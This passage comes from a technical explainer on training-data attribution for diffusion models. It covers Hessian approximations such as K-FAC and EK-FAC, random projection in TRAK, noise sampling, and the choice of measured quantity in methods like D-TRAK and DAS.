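In 2017 Koh and Liang got around the size of the Hessian by never writing it out. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix, at about the cost of computing a gradient. Starting from $r_0 = v$, one repeats

$$r_j = v + (I - \alpha H)\, r_{j-1}$$

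where $v$ is the gradient that we want to multiply by $H^{-1}$ and $\alpha$ is a small constant. Eventually $\alpha r_j$ settles at $H^{-1}v$. In the one-parameter example, with $\alpha = 0.25$, it passes through the same values on the way to $-6$ as unrolled differentiation did. For a neural network this often takes thousands of steps, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, and each new query needs its own run. More recent work replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easy to store and invert, and that one has to compute only once per model.

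### Two approximations to the Hessian

The denoising loss has two stages: the network's prediction of the noise, and the squared error of that prediction. For one noisy image, the Hessian of the squared error is

$$2J^{\top}J \;-\; 2\sum_k r_k\,\nabla^2_\theta\, \epsilon_{\theta,k}$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every predicted noise value with respect to every parameter, and $r_k$ is the error in the $k$-th predicted value, $\epsilon_{\theta,k}$.

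The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) keeps only the first term. Averaged over training images, noise levels and noise draws, it is

$$\mathrm{GGN} = \mathbb{E}_{n,\,t,\,\epsilon}\big[\,2\,J^{\top}J\,\big]$$

This is the Hessian we would get if the network's output were a linear function of its parameters. It never has negative eigenvalues, so it avoids the problem of directions in which the loss curves downwards. The missing term would also be zero if the network predicted the noise perfectly, which no diffusion model can do. But the term still averages to zero if the network predicts the average noise for each noisy image, because its errors cancel out.

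The Jacobian is itself too large to compute. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, it has 3,072 rows and 38.3 million columns, and every noisy image has a different one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore estimate the GGN by drawing a vector $\eta$ of random Gaussian numbers, one for each predicted value, and computing $J^{\top}\eta$, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The expected value of $(J^{\top}\eta)(J^{\top}\eta)^{\top}$ is exactly $J^{\top}J$, so they average it over many draws of $\eta$. In code, this means replacing the true noise with a target sampled from the model, which is the network's own prediction plus $\eta$, and computing the gradient of the loss as usual.

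Earlier attribution methods for diffusion models had implicitly used a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. These include TRAK, as Georgiev and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models, and D-TRAK, a variant by Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues. The empirical Fisher multiplies each training image's loss gradient by itself:

$$\mathrm{Fisher}_{\mathrm{emp}} = \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[\,\nabla\ell(\theta, x_n)\,\nabla\ell(\theta, x_n)^{\top}\,\big]$$

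where $\ell$ is the denoising loss, already averaged over noise. One can derive this matrix in the same way as the GGN, but the quantity that has to be linear in the parameters is now $\exp(-\ell)$ instead of the network's output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer the GGN because this is a much stricter condition. A network could be perfectly linear and still violate it, since the squared error is not linear.

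The one-parameter example shows how much the two matrices can differ. The model's output is $\theta$ itself, so $J = 1$ and the GGN is 2, which is exactly the Hessian. At $\theta^* = 4$, the gradients for the points 1, 2, 3 and 10 are 6, 4, 2 and $-12$. The empirical Fisher is the average of their squares, which is 50. Using it in place of the Hessian would change the predicted shift from removing the 10 from $-1.5$ to $-0.06$. The ranking of the four points would stay the same, because every estimate shrinks by the same factor. In a model with many parameters, the factor differs from one direction to another, so the ranking can change.

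The empirical Fisher also misses most directions, because it is a sum of one product per training image and can capture curvature in at most as many directions as there are images. For CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 pictures of cars and horses from CIFAR-10, that is at most 5,000 directions out of 38.3 million. The estimate is also biased when the number of noise draws is limited, because squaring a noisy average adds the variance of that average to the result.

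In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' tests, the GGN gave only slightly better attributions than the empirical Fisher. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for a different score. K-FAC, a further approximation that Mlodozeniec and colleagues applied before comparing the matrices, helps explain the small gap in their tests. It had already made up for the directions that the empirical Fisher lacks, and in the version they recommend, the two matrices then differ only in whether the targets come from the model or from the real noise.

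### K-FAC for one layer

Neither matrix is smaller than the Hessian. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up about 4 terabytes. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the block with two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which together take up about 8 megabytes. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to train networks faster.

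K-FAC uses the structure of a layer's gradient. Let $a$ be the vector of inputs to the layer, and $b$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_i b_j$, so in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, all million gradients can be computed from 2,000 numbers.

The curvature between two weights, one connecting input $i$ to output $j$ and the other connecting input $k$ to output $l$, is the average of the product of their gradients. K-FAC splits this average in two:

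$$\mathbb{E}[a_i b_j\, a_k b_l] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[a_i a_k]\;\mathbb{E}[b_j b_l]$$

For the layer as a whole, this becomes

$$G_{\text{layer}} \;\approx\; A \otimes B, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \quad B = \mathbb{E}[b b^{\top}]$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the inputs and the output gradients vary independently. K-FAC assumes that they do. It also assumes that there is no curvature between weights in different layers, so that one can invert the matrix one layer at a time.

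To multiply a vector by the inverse, one arranges its entries in a matrix $V$ of the same shape as the layer's weights and computes

$$(A \otimes B)^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(V) = \mathrm{vec}\big(B^{-1}\, V A^{-1}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ turns a matrix back into a vector. Inverting the full block for the layer would take on the order of $10^{18}$ operations. Inverting $A$ and $B$ takes about $2 \times 10^9$, and so does each product with a vector.

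For the whole CIFAR-10 model, the inverse takes up 1.57 gigabytes, which is about ten times the size of the network's parameters but less than a millionth the size of the full matrix.

### The EK-FAC correction

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight and there are two training examples. The input and the output gradient are both 1 for the first example and both 3 for the second. The weight's gradients are then 1 and 9, and the average of their squares is 41. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, which are both 5, and gets 25. It underestimates the curvature here because large inputs and large output gradients occur together.

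Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, measures this average directly. In a larger layer, it starts by finding the eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$. Together they define a million directions in the space of the layer's weights. Under K-FAC, the curvature in each direction is an eigenvalue of $A$ times an eigenvalue of $B$, so 2,000 numbers determine a million curvatures. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces the curvatures with

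$$\Lambda_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((Q_A \otimes Q_B)^{\top} g\big)_i^2\Big]$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ contain the eigenvectors and $g$ is the gradient of the layer's weights. In words, one measures how much of each gradient lies along direction $i$, squares it and averages the squares. In the single-weight example this gives 41.

The correction needs another pass over the data, because the curvatures can be measured only once the directions are known. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used 125 noise draws per image to find the directions and another 125 to measure the curvatures. Storing the curvatures raises the memory for the example layer from 8 to 12 megabytes. EK-FAC needs more memory relative to the weights when a layer has unequal numbers of inputs and outputs. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, it takes up more than five times as much memory as the weights. Grosse and colleagues applied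 EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and had to split the matrices into smaller blocks for their largest models.

EK-FAC still uses K-FAC's approximate directions and ignores curvature between layers, but the correction improved the attributions in every configuration that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried.

### Convolutions and attention

So far each weight has been used once per image. The networks in diffusion models reuse most of their weights many times. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and an attention layer applies the same matrices to every patch. The gradient of such a layer is a sum over positions,

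$$\sum_{m} b_m a_m^{\top}$$

and no longer the product of one input vector and one output gradient. Before 2024 it was not widely understood that K-FAC could handle this. Yongchan Kwon and colleagues, who attributed the outputs of fine-tuned diffusion models in 2023, chose another approximation because they thought K-FAC depended too heavily on the network's architecture.

K-FAC can be extended in two ways. K-FAC-expand treats every position as a separate example, multiplying each input vector by itself before adding up the results. K-FAC-reduce adds up the inputs over all positions, and likewise the output gradients, before multiplying. The two perform about equally well for speeding up training, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that K-FAC-expand did noticeably better for attribution in diffusion models. They are cautious about the reason, but point out that K-FAC-expand is exact within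 each layer for a purely linear network that predicts noise.

Treating positions as separate examples ignores the similarity between neighbouring parts of an image. Grosse and colleagues describe the same problem for the words of a text. If the gradients at $T$ positions are independent, the curvature of their sum is $T$ times that of one position, but if they are identical, it is $T^2$ times as large. Some directions in weight space will be closer to the first case and others to the second, so no single rescaling can correct the error. EK-FAC also reduces this error, because it measures the curvatures with the whole gradient, after the sum over positions.

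Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this approach for all the convolutions and linear maps in their networks, including those inside attention. They leave out the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, so the scores exclude any influence that passes only through those parameters.

### Damping

Even after these approximations, some directions have almost no curvature, so the inverse still needs damping. EK-FAC already provides the eigenvalues, so damping only requires adding the constant $\lambda$ to each one.

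Suppose one direction has curvature 1 and another 0.001. Without damping, the inverse multiplies a gradient's component along the flatter direction by 1,000. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it multiplies that component by only 91, and the component along the steeper direction by 0.99 instead of 1. With a very large $\lambda$, both factors are nearly the same, and the influence score becomes a plain inner product of two gradients, with no adjustment for curvature.

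The right amount of damping is hard to know in advance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran each method with a default damping value and with the best value they could find. TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely when the damping was too small, and lost accuracy when it was poorly suited to the problem. Any sufficiently small value worked reasonably well for K-FAC, whose default was $10^{-8}$.

This difference matters because finding the damping value that gives the best LDS requires models retrained on subsets of the data. The benchmark for each CIFAR dataset used 500 of them. Anyone who could retrain a large model that many times would have much less need of influence functions. In practice, then, users can't count on getting scores as good as those TRAK or D-TRAK reaches with tuned damping.

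The empirical Fisher probably explains part of the sensitivity. On CIFAR-2, TRAK builds a matrix with 32,768 rows from only 5,000 gradients, so the matrix has no inverse without damping.

### Random projection and the distortion it adds

TRAK makes the calculation affordable by shortening the gradients instead of factorising the curvature. It multiplies every gradient by a random matrix $P$ with far fewer rows than columns, and then does everything else in the smaller space:

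$$\tilde\tau_\lambda(g, g') = (Pg)^{\top}\big(P F P^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} P g'$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for a training image, $g'$ is the gradient for the query, and $F$ is the curvature matrix. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, $P$ reduced each gradient from 38.3 million numbers to 32,768. The projected gradients of all 50,000 images took up 6.6 gigabytes instead of 7.7 terabytes, and the inverse matrix took up 4.3 gigabytes.

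The random matrix itself can be very large. Park and colleagues calculate that, for a network with 300 million weights, even a projection to 1,024 dimensions would need a matrix of more than a terabyte. Their software generates the entries on the graphics processor as it needs them, so it never stores the matrix. Because the entries are pseudo-random, the result is also reproducible.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the usual justification for such projections, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, is not enough to ensure accurate influence scores. The lemma guarantees that a random projection roughly preserves the distances between $n$ vectors, using a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. But influence depends on the inverse of the curvature matrix, and projection changes the matrix before the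 inversion. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse magnifies any error a thousandfold, so a projection can nearly preserve all distances and still produce the wrong influence scores.

They prove that, without damping, a projection preserves the scores only if it keeps distinct all the directions in which $F$ has any curvature, so it needs at least as many dimensions as there are such directions. When a network has more parameters than there are training images, that number is usually close to the number of images. For CIFAR-10 this would mean about 50,000 dimensions, more than the 32,768 in the experiments above, and the requirement grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

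Damping lowers the requirement. What matters then is the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda}$$

where $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is far above $\lambda$, and hardly at all if it is far below. For example, suppose that 10 directions have curvature 1 and 990 have curvature 0.0001. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the effective dimension is about 20 instead of 1,000. To keep the error below a fraction $\varepsilon$, the projection needs a number of dimensions proportional to $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$.

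Hu and colleagues checked this on three small image classifiers, each with 5,000 training examples. The projection error began to fall once the number of dimensions reached roughly $d_\lambda$, but getting close to the best possible LDS took 10 to 100 times as many dimensions. They also found that an accurate projection doesn't guarantee good attributions. Strong damping makes the projection more accurate, but the score being approximated then loses much of the information about curvature. The best LDS came at intermediate values of $\lambda$. They recommend choosing $\lambda$ by its LDS first and the number of dimensions afterwards, which still requires retrained models to measure the LDS.

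Projection also introduces an error when scoring a newly generated image. The image's gradient usually has a component perpendicular to all the directions in which the training gradients produce curvature. This component contributes nothing to the exact score, but projection doesn't keep it exactly perpendicular to those directions, so some of it affects the projected score. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of projected dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

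Another theoretical paper, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), compares projection with TRAK's other approximations. TRAK replaces the model with a linear one, which causes substantial error, but TRAK can still distinguish highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Projection can add significant further error, and with too few dimensions TRAK may no longer identify the influential examples reliably. The formal results apply to models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas diffusion models usually have more.

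In experiments with diffusion models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues could not use a much smaller projection without significantly lowering TRAK's best results. They also had to store the projected gradients at 32 bits, because the software's default of 16 bits made the results much worse. Nobody has established how the number of dimensions should grow with the size of the network. Liu and colleagues cite the distortion from projection as a reason for using K-FAC instead.

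### Computing each training gradient once

Once K-FAC is used to approximate the curvature, the main expense for a large model is computing the gradients of the training images. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing the gradients for a language model's whole training set would cost millions of dollars, as much as training the model. A naive implementation would repeat this computation for every query.

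One way to reduce the computation is to examine fewer training examples. For some queries, Grosse and colleagues kept only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. They warn that this biases the results, since it hides any influence from texts related in meaning but not in wording. A filter based on visual similarity would likewise hide any influence from images that don't look like the generated one, and would bring back the assumption that influence requires resemblance.

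Query batching avoids this by sharing the work. The gradient of a training image doesn't depend on the query, so one can process many queries together:

1. For each query, compute the gradient of the measurement, multiply it by the inverse curvature matrix and store the result.
2. Go through the training images one at a time and compute each image's gradient.
3. Take the inner product of that gradient with every stored query vector, record the scores and discard the gradient.

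The query vectors all have to be in memory at once, unlike the training gradients. For the CIFAR-10 model, 200 query vectors would take 31 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry, so it helps to compress them.

Grosse and colleagues treated each layer's part of a query vector as a matrix and replaced it with a rank-32 approximation. This hardly changed the influence scores, and for a 1,000-by-1,000 layer it reduces a million numbers to 64,000. Low-rank compression worked much less well when Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried it on diffusion models. Quantisation, which rounds every entry to one of 256 values so that it fits in 8 bits, barely changed the ranking of the training images and reduced the 200 query vectors to 7.7 gigabytes.

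They suggest that low-rank approximation works poorly here because the gradient is averaged over noise. In a language model, each word or part of a word contributes a single product $b a^{\top}$ to a layer's gradient, so the gradient's rank can't exceed the length of the text. The gradient of the denoising loss sums such products over many noise levels and noise draws, as well as over positions in the image. Its rank can therefore be high, and a rank-32 approximation discards too much. Quantisation doesn't depend on the gradient having low rank, but it compresses the gradient only fourfold.

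*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) projects gradients, stores each resulting number in one bit, and tests the method on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Retraining models of that size would take too much compute, so the paper instead checks whether the compressed scores rank training examples in the same order as EK-FAC. On the much smaller GPT-2, settings that agreed better with EK-FAC generally also had a higher LDS. Agreement with EK-FAC is therefore a reasonable substitute for LDS when nothing better is available, but it doesn't detect errors that EK-FAC itself makes.

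### Published running times

Mlodozeniec and colleagues report how long the main steps took on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, for 200 queries at a time:

| Dataset | Training images | Noise draws per image | Fitting the curvature (K-FAC) | Training gradients (K-FAC) | Training gradients (TRAK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5,000 | 250 | 3 h 31 min | 35 min | 1 h 32 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35 h 2 min | 5 h 43 min | 15 h 15 min |
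| ArtBench-10 | 50,000 | 125 | 32 h 48 min | 18 h 57 min | 23 h 59 min |

The remaining steps took minutes. For CIFAR-10, the total is about 41 hours with K-FAC and 15.5 hours with TRAK, so K-FAC is slower for a first batch of queries. Most of K-FAC's time goes into fitting the curvature, which only has to be done once per model. A second batch of 200 queries would therefore take under six hours, or less than two minutes per query. TRAK's total excludes the time needed to tune its damping.

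A query that arrives on its own takes much more computation, because its gradient can be computed in less than a second but going through the training images again takes almost six hours. The alternative is to multiply the training gradients by the inverse curvature matrix in advance and store the results. At 8 bits per entry, that would take 1.9 terabytes for CIFAR-10, nearly 300 times as much storage as TRAK's projected gradients. Projection therefore still has an advantage for a service that answers queries one by one, and some newer methods avoid computing gradients for each query.

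### Fewer noise draws

All these times depend on the number of noise draws per image. Halving the number of draws would about halve the time needed to compute the gradients, but would make them noisier. Bettencourt, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers*, looked for ways to get the same accuracy from fewer draws.

When one picks $K$ noise levels independently at random and draws fresh noise for each, the variance of the estimated gradient is

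$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{levels}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{K}$$

The first part arises because the gradient differs between noise levels, and the second because it differs between noise draws at the same level. Stratified sampling removes most of the first part by dividing the range of noise levels into $K$ equal sections and picking one level from each, instead of picking levels at random from the whole range.

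Suppose an entry of the gradient is 0 in the lower half of the noise levels and 2 in the upper half, so its true average is 1. Two random draws have a 50% chance of landing in the same half, which gives an estimate of 0 or 2. Stratified sampling takes one draw from each half, so the estimate is always 1.

Bettencourt and colleagues tested this on Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. They used a method called MOTIVE, which scores training videos by how closely their gradients line up with the gradient of the query. They then measured how well the rankings from a limited number of draws correlated with a reference ranking:

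| Draws per video | Correlation, random levels | Correlation, stratified levels | Random draws needed per stratified draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 2.9 |
| 768 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.3 |

Stratified sampling was better at every number of draws and adds almost no computation. Its score at 768 draws is perfect by construction, because the team computed the reference that way. The correlations therefore measure how much of the ranking is random error, not whether the ranking is correct. They still give reason for caution about attributions computed from few draws, since the ranking from 16 randomly chosen noise levels had little in common with the one the same method produces with enough draws.

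Two other techniques from the paper are less useful for attribution than for guiding the creation of 3D objects with a diffusion model. One is to sample more often from the noise levels where gradients are large, but in attribution the gradients were about equally large at all levels. The other is to prepare an image or video once and add noise to it many times. This saves a lot of computation when the preparation is compute-intensive, as with rendering a 3D scene. In attribution, preparation only involves encoding the training example, which takes roughly as much compute as a single noise draw, so reusing it saves less.

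Liu and colleagues use the same noise levels and the same noise for the query and every training image, rather than changing the number of draws. When they drew the noise independently for each image, their accuracy score fell by 9.2%, from 0.835 to 0.758 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than removing random images. They argue that independent draws make the comparison reflect differences in the noise as well as in the images. The gain may not carry over to ordinary influence functions, which average each gradient over noise before comparing it with another. Liu and colleagues compare the gradients at each draw and then average the squared results, so shared noise is part of what their score measures.

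## Which property of the output should be measured?

An influence function can only predict the change in a number, so explaining why a model produced a particular picture requires choosing a number to measure. It must vary smoothly with the model's parameters, because the formula uses its gradient. The choice affects which training images rank highest. The denoising loss on the query is the usual choice, but there are several alternatives, and in some tests a function with no theoretical justification has worked better.

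### Stand-ins for the probability of a picture

The most natural property to measure is the log-probability that the model generates the query. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the example of copyright infringement, where one might ask whether removing certain works from the training data would make the model substantially less likely to generate a picture. Because this probability is hard to compute and differentiate, they consider three stand-ins: the denoising loss, the evidence lower bound and the probability of the sampling path.

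The denoising loss is only loosely tied to the probability, because it leaves out the weights that the theory attaches to the noise levels. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) keeps those weights. The log-probability can never be lower than this bound. Apart from constants, the bound is the negative of

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\left[\frac{1}{2\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\alpha_t}\left(\frac{\beta_t}{\sigma_t}\right)^{2}\;\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon\big\rVert^2\right]$$

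where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added between levels $t-1$ and $t$, $\alpha_t$ is $1-\beta_t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the fresh noise that the sampler adds when it moves down from level $t$. With Ho and colleagues' schedule and $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$, the weight is 0.5 at the lowest noise level and about 0.0055 at level 500. The ELBO therefore depends mainly on how the model handles an almost clean picture, whereas the denoising loss counts all levels equally.

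Both numbers use fresh noise, so neither depends on how the model arrived at this particular picture. The probability of the sampling path does. If someone has saved every intermediate image, from the pure noise $x_T$ to the finished picture $x_0$, one can compute

$$\log p_\theta(x_0, \ldots, x_T) = \log p(x_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)$$

Each step is a random draw around a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t, t)$ that the network determines, so every term in the sum is a constant minus $\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$. The sum is easy to differentiate, but it measures the probability of only one of the many paths that lead to the same picture. Removing an artist's work could make this path less probable and another one more probable. The formula is also undefined for samplers that add no fresh noise, because $\sigma_t$ is then zero.

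### One step of generation at a time

Georgiev and colleagues argue for attributing each step of generation separately. They take an unfinished image $x_t$ and consider all the final images that could still come from it. At the start, these include every image the model can generate. The range narrows as generation continues, until only the finished image is left.

In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues took a picture of a horse generated by a CIFAR-10 model, resumed generation many times from different steps, and used a classifier to count how many of the results were horses. The share rose steeply between steps 650 and 500, so this interval determined that the picture would show a horse. The training images with the most positive influence began to show horses at around step 575. From about step 500, the images with the most negative influence showed horses too. Their explanation is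 that by then no training image could turn the picture into anything but a horse, so the negative influence was instead on features that were still undecided, such as the horse's colour.

The ideal measurement would be the probability of the final pictures that can still result from $x_t$. Two simplifications make it affordable. Instead of generating many final pictures, Georgiev and colleagues use a single estimate,

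$$\hat{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

which is the half-finished image with all the predicted noise removed at once. It approximates the average of the possible final pictures. They then replace the probability of this estimate with its denoising loss at level $t$ alone:

$$f_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big\lVert \epsilon_i - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat{x}_t + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_i,\; t\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

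where $\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_k$ are fresh draws of noise. The gradient of $f_t$ takes one backward pass per draw, whereas differentiating the whole generation process would mean going back through hundreds of steps. The simplification is crudest early on, when the possible pictures differ so much that their average is a blur the model would never generate.

Georgiev and colleagues combined this measurement with TRAK, averaging over 100 models trained on CIFAR-10 and 50 latent diffusion models trained on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs. They compared the results with pixel similarity and CLIP similarity. Pixel similarity was competitive on CIFAR-10, especially early in generation, but only TRAK predicted the effects of retraining at every stage on both datasets. Removing TRAK's top-ranked images for step 400 also changed the range of possible pictures more than removing the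 most similar images did.

Measuring influence at each diffusion step produces a separate ranking of the training images for every step. The same training image can have a positive influence at early steps and a negative one later, so there is no obvious way to merge these into a single ranking for the finished image.

### A substitute that should not have worked

The most puzzling result about measurements comes from Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*. They began with TRAK, using the denoising loss as the measurement, and then replaced the loss inside the formula with other functions. One was the squared size of the network's output:

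$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{square}}(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\big[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\big]$$

This is the denoising loss with the true noise replaced by zero, and diffusion models are not trained to minimise it. It measures how much noise the network predicts, but not whether the prediction is right.

Zheng and colleagues tested the functions on CIFAR-2, the set of 5,000 small photographs, by retraining models on random subsets. The number to be predicted was always the change in the true denoising loss, so the true loss should have had an advantage. These are the LDS results for generated images, with gradients averaged over 10 or 1,000 noise levels:

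| Function inside the formula | LDS, 10 levels | LDS, 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss (TRAK) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| ELBO | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Squared size of the output | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Average of the output values | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Largest output value, ignoring sign | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The squared size with 10 noise levels matched the true loss with 1,000. Zheng and colleagues named the resulting method D-TRAK.

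To look more closely, they compared the gradients of the two functions:

$$\nabla\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\,2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)^{\top}\nabla\epsilon_\theta\,\big], \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{square}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,2\,\epsilon_\theta^{\top}\,\nabla\epsilon_\theta\,\big]$$

The loss and the substitute both combine the same derivatives of the network's output, $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, but the loss weights them by the prediction error and the substitute by the prediction itself. Zheng and colleagues then tried weights of the form $\eta\,\epsilon_\theta - (1-\eta)\,\epsilon$. Setting $\eta$ to 0.5 gives the true loss, 1 gives the squared size, and 0 uses only the random noise. The LDS was lowest at 0.5, the theoretically correct choice, and rose steadily as $\eta$ moved away from it in either direction.

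D-TRAK also beat TRAK on CIFAR-10, on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and on two subsets of ArtBench, for which the team fine-tuned the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. It also did better in tests that don't involve the denoising loss. For 60 generated images per dataset, Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and generated the pictures again from the same noise. Removing D-TRAK's choices changed the pictures more. The median distance in pixel space between old and new pictures was 9.0 for D-TRAK and 5.9 for TRAK on CIFAR-2, and 15.1 and 11.0 on CelebA.

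Part of the gap between TRAK and D-TRAK depends on how TRAK is used. These comparisons used gradients from the fully trained model. D-TRAK works best with that model, but TRAK works better with a version saved earlier in training. On one of the ArtBench subsets, TRAK came close to D-TRAK when it used the best saved version and 1,000 noise levels. But finding the best version requires scoring many saved versions against retrained models.

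Zheng and colleagues suggest that the substitutes retain more of the information in $\nabla\epsilon_\theta$, but they say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation.

### Where the advantage might come from

D-TRAK may owe some of its success to a better curvature matrix and not to a better measurement. The substitution affects three parts of its formula: the query's gradient, the training images' gradients, and the curvature matrix, which TRAK builds from the training gradients. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the curvature matrix changes only because it is an empirical Fisher. The GGN doesn't contain the true noise, so setting the noise to zero wouldn't change it. Their own method, which uses the GGN and the ordinary loss, had a higher LDS than D-TRAK in every setting they tried, which is consistent with this explanation.

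Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, look for the problem in the loss itself. They argue that the loss compares a model's prediction with the true noise, when the question is how the predictions of two models differ from each other. If removing a training image changes the prediction by $\delta$, the loss changes by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,2(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)^{\top}\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\big]$$

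An influence function keeps only the part that is linear in $\delta$, so it detects changes that move the prediction towards or away from the true noise but misses changes at right angles to the error.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the true noise is $(1, 1)$, the original model predicts $(1, 0)$, and a model retrained without some artwork predicts $(0, 1)$. Each model gets one pixel right and one wrong, so both have a loss of 1, and the change in loss is zero even though the predictions disagree about every pixel. The squared size of the output is also 1 for both models, but the squared difference between their predictions is 2.

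Lin and colleagues give the example of a model trained on cats and dogs that generates a cat. If we remove all the cats from the training data and retrain, the same starting noise gives a dog, yet they say the loss may hardly change. This is plausible if each model's loss is measured on the picture it generates. It is less convincing if the loss is measured on the original cat, since a model trained only on dogs would probably be worse at removing noise from that picture.

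They also generated 60 images with a CIFAR-2 model, removed 1,000 random training images, retrained, and generated the 60 images again. The distance between the old and new versions of an image had a correlation of 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. The change in predicted noise seems to be the better predictor, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in distance. With 60 images, the margins of error are wide, roughly 0.00 to 0.48 for the loss and 0.26 to 0.66 for the predicted noise.

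### Measuring the difference between two predictions

The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) is Lin and colleagues' estimate of how far the predictions of the original and retrained models would differ on noisy versions of the query:

$$\mathrm{DAS}(z) \approx \mathbb{E}_{t,\,\epsilon}\big[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon_{\theta\setminus z}(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\big]$$

where $\theta\setminus z$ stands for the parameters of a model retrained without image $z$, and $x_t$ is the query with noise added.

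This measurement can't go straight into the influence formula. The difference is zero when the two models are the same, and it can only grow from there, so its gradient at the original parameters is also zero. The formula would give every training image a score of zero. Lin and colleagues instead approximate the prediction before squaring anything:

1. Estimate how removing $z$ would change the parameters, using a Newton step with the correction for leverage.
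2. Multiply this change by the Jacobian of the noise prediction on the query, which gives the change in every predicted value.
3. Square these changes, add them up, and average over noise levels and noise draws.

They compared DAS with TRAK and D-TRAK on generated images, using 100 noise levels. ArtBench-2 and ArtBench-5 contain paintings in two and five styles.

| Dataset | Training images | LDS, TRAK | LDS, D-TRAK | LDS, DAS |
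|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| ArtBench-2 | 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| ArtBench-5 | 12,500 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

In the same comparison, Georgiev and colleagues' step-by-step method scored between 0.07 and 0.13. This is not surprising, because they designed it for half-finished images and the test was about finished ones.

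The table doesn't show why DAS does better. Lin and colleagues kept the denoising loss as the number to be predicted so that the comparison would be fair to the older methods. So DAS was better at predicting a quantity that they consider a poor guide to the output. Their argument explains why a method might predict changes in pictures better than TRAK, but not why it would predict changes in the loss better. D-TRAK's results leave the same question open.

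Squaring also has drawbacks. It removes the sign of the difference, so DAS can't distinguish an image that helped the model produce the query from one that hindered it. And adding the scores of several images doesn't give the effect of removing them together. If removing one image shifts the prediction one way and removing another shifts it the opposite way, both images have positive scores, but removing both may change nothing.

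### From the score function to a gradient formula

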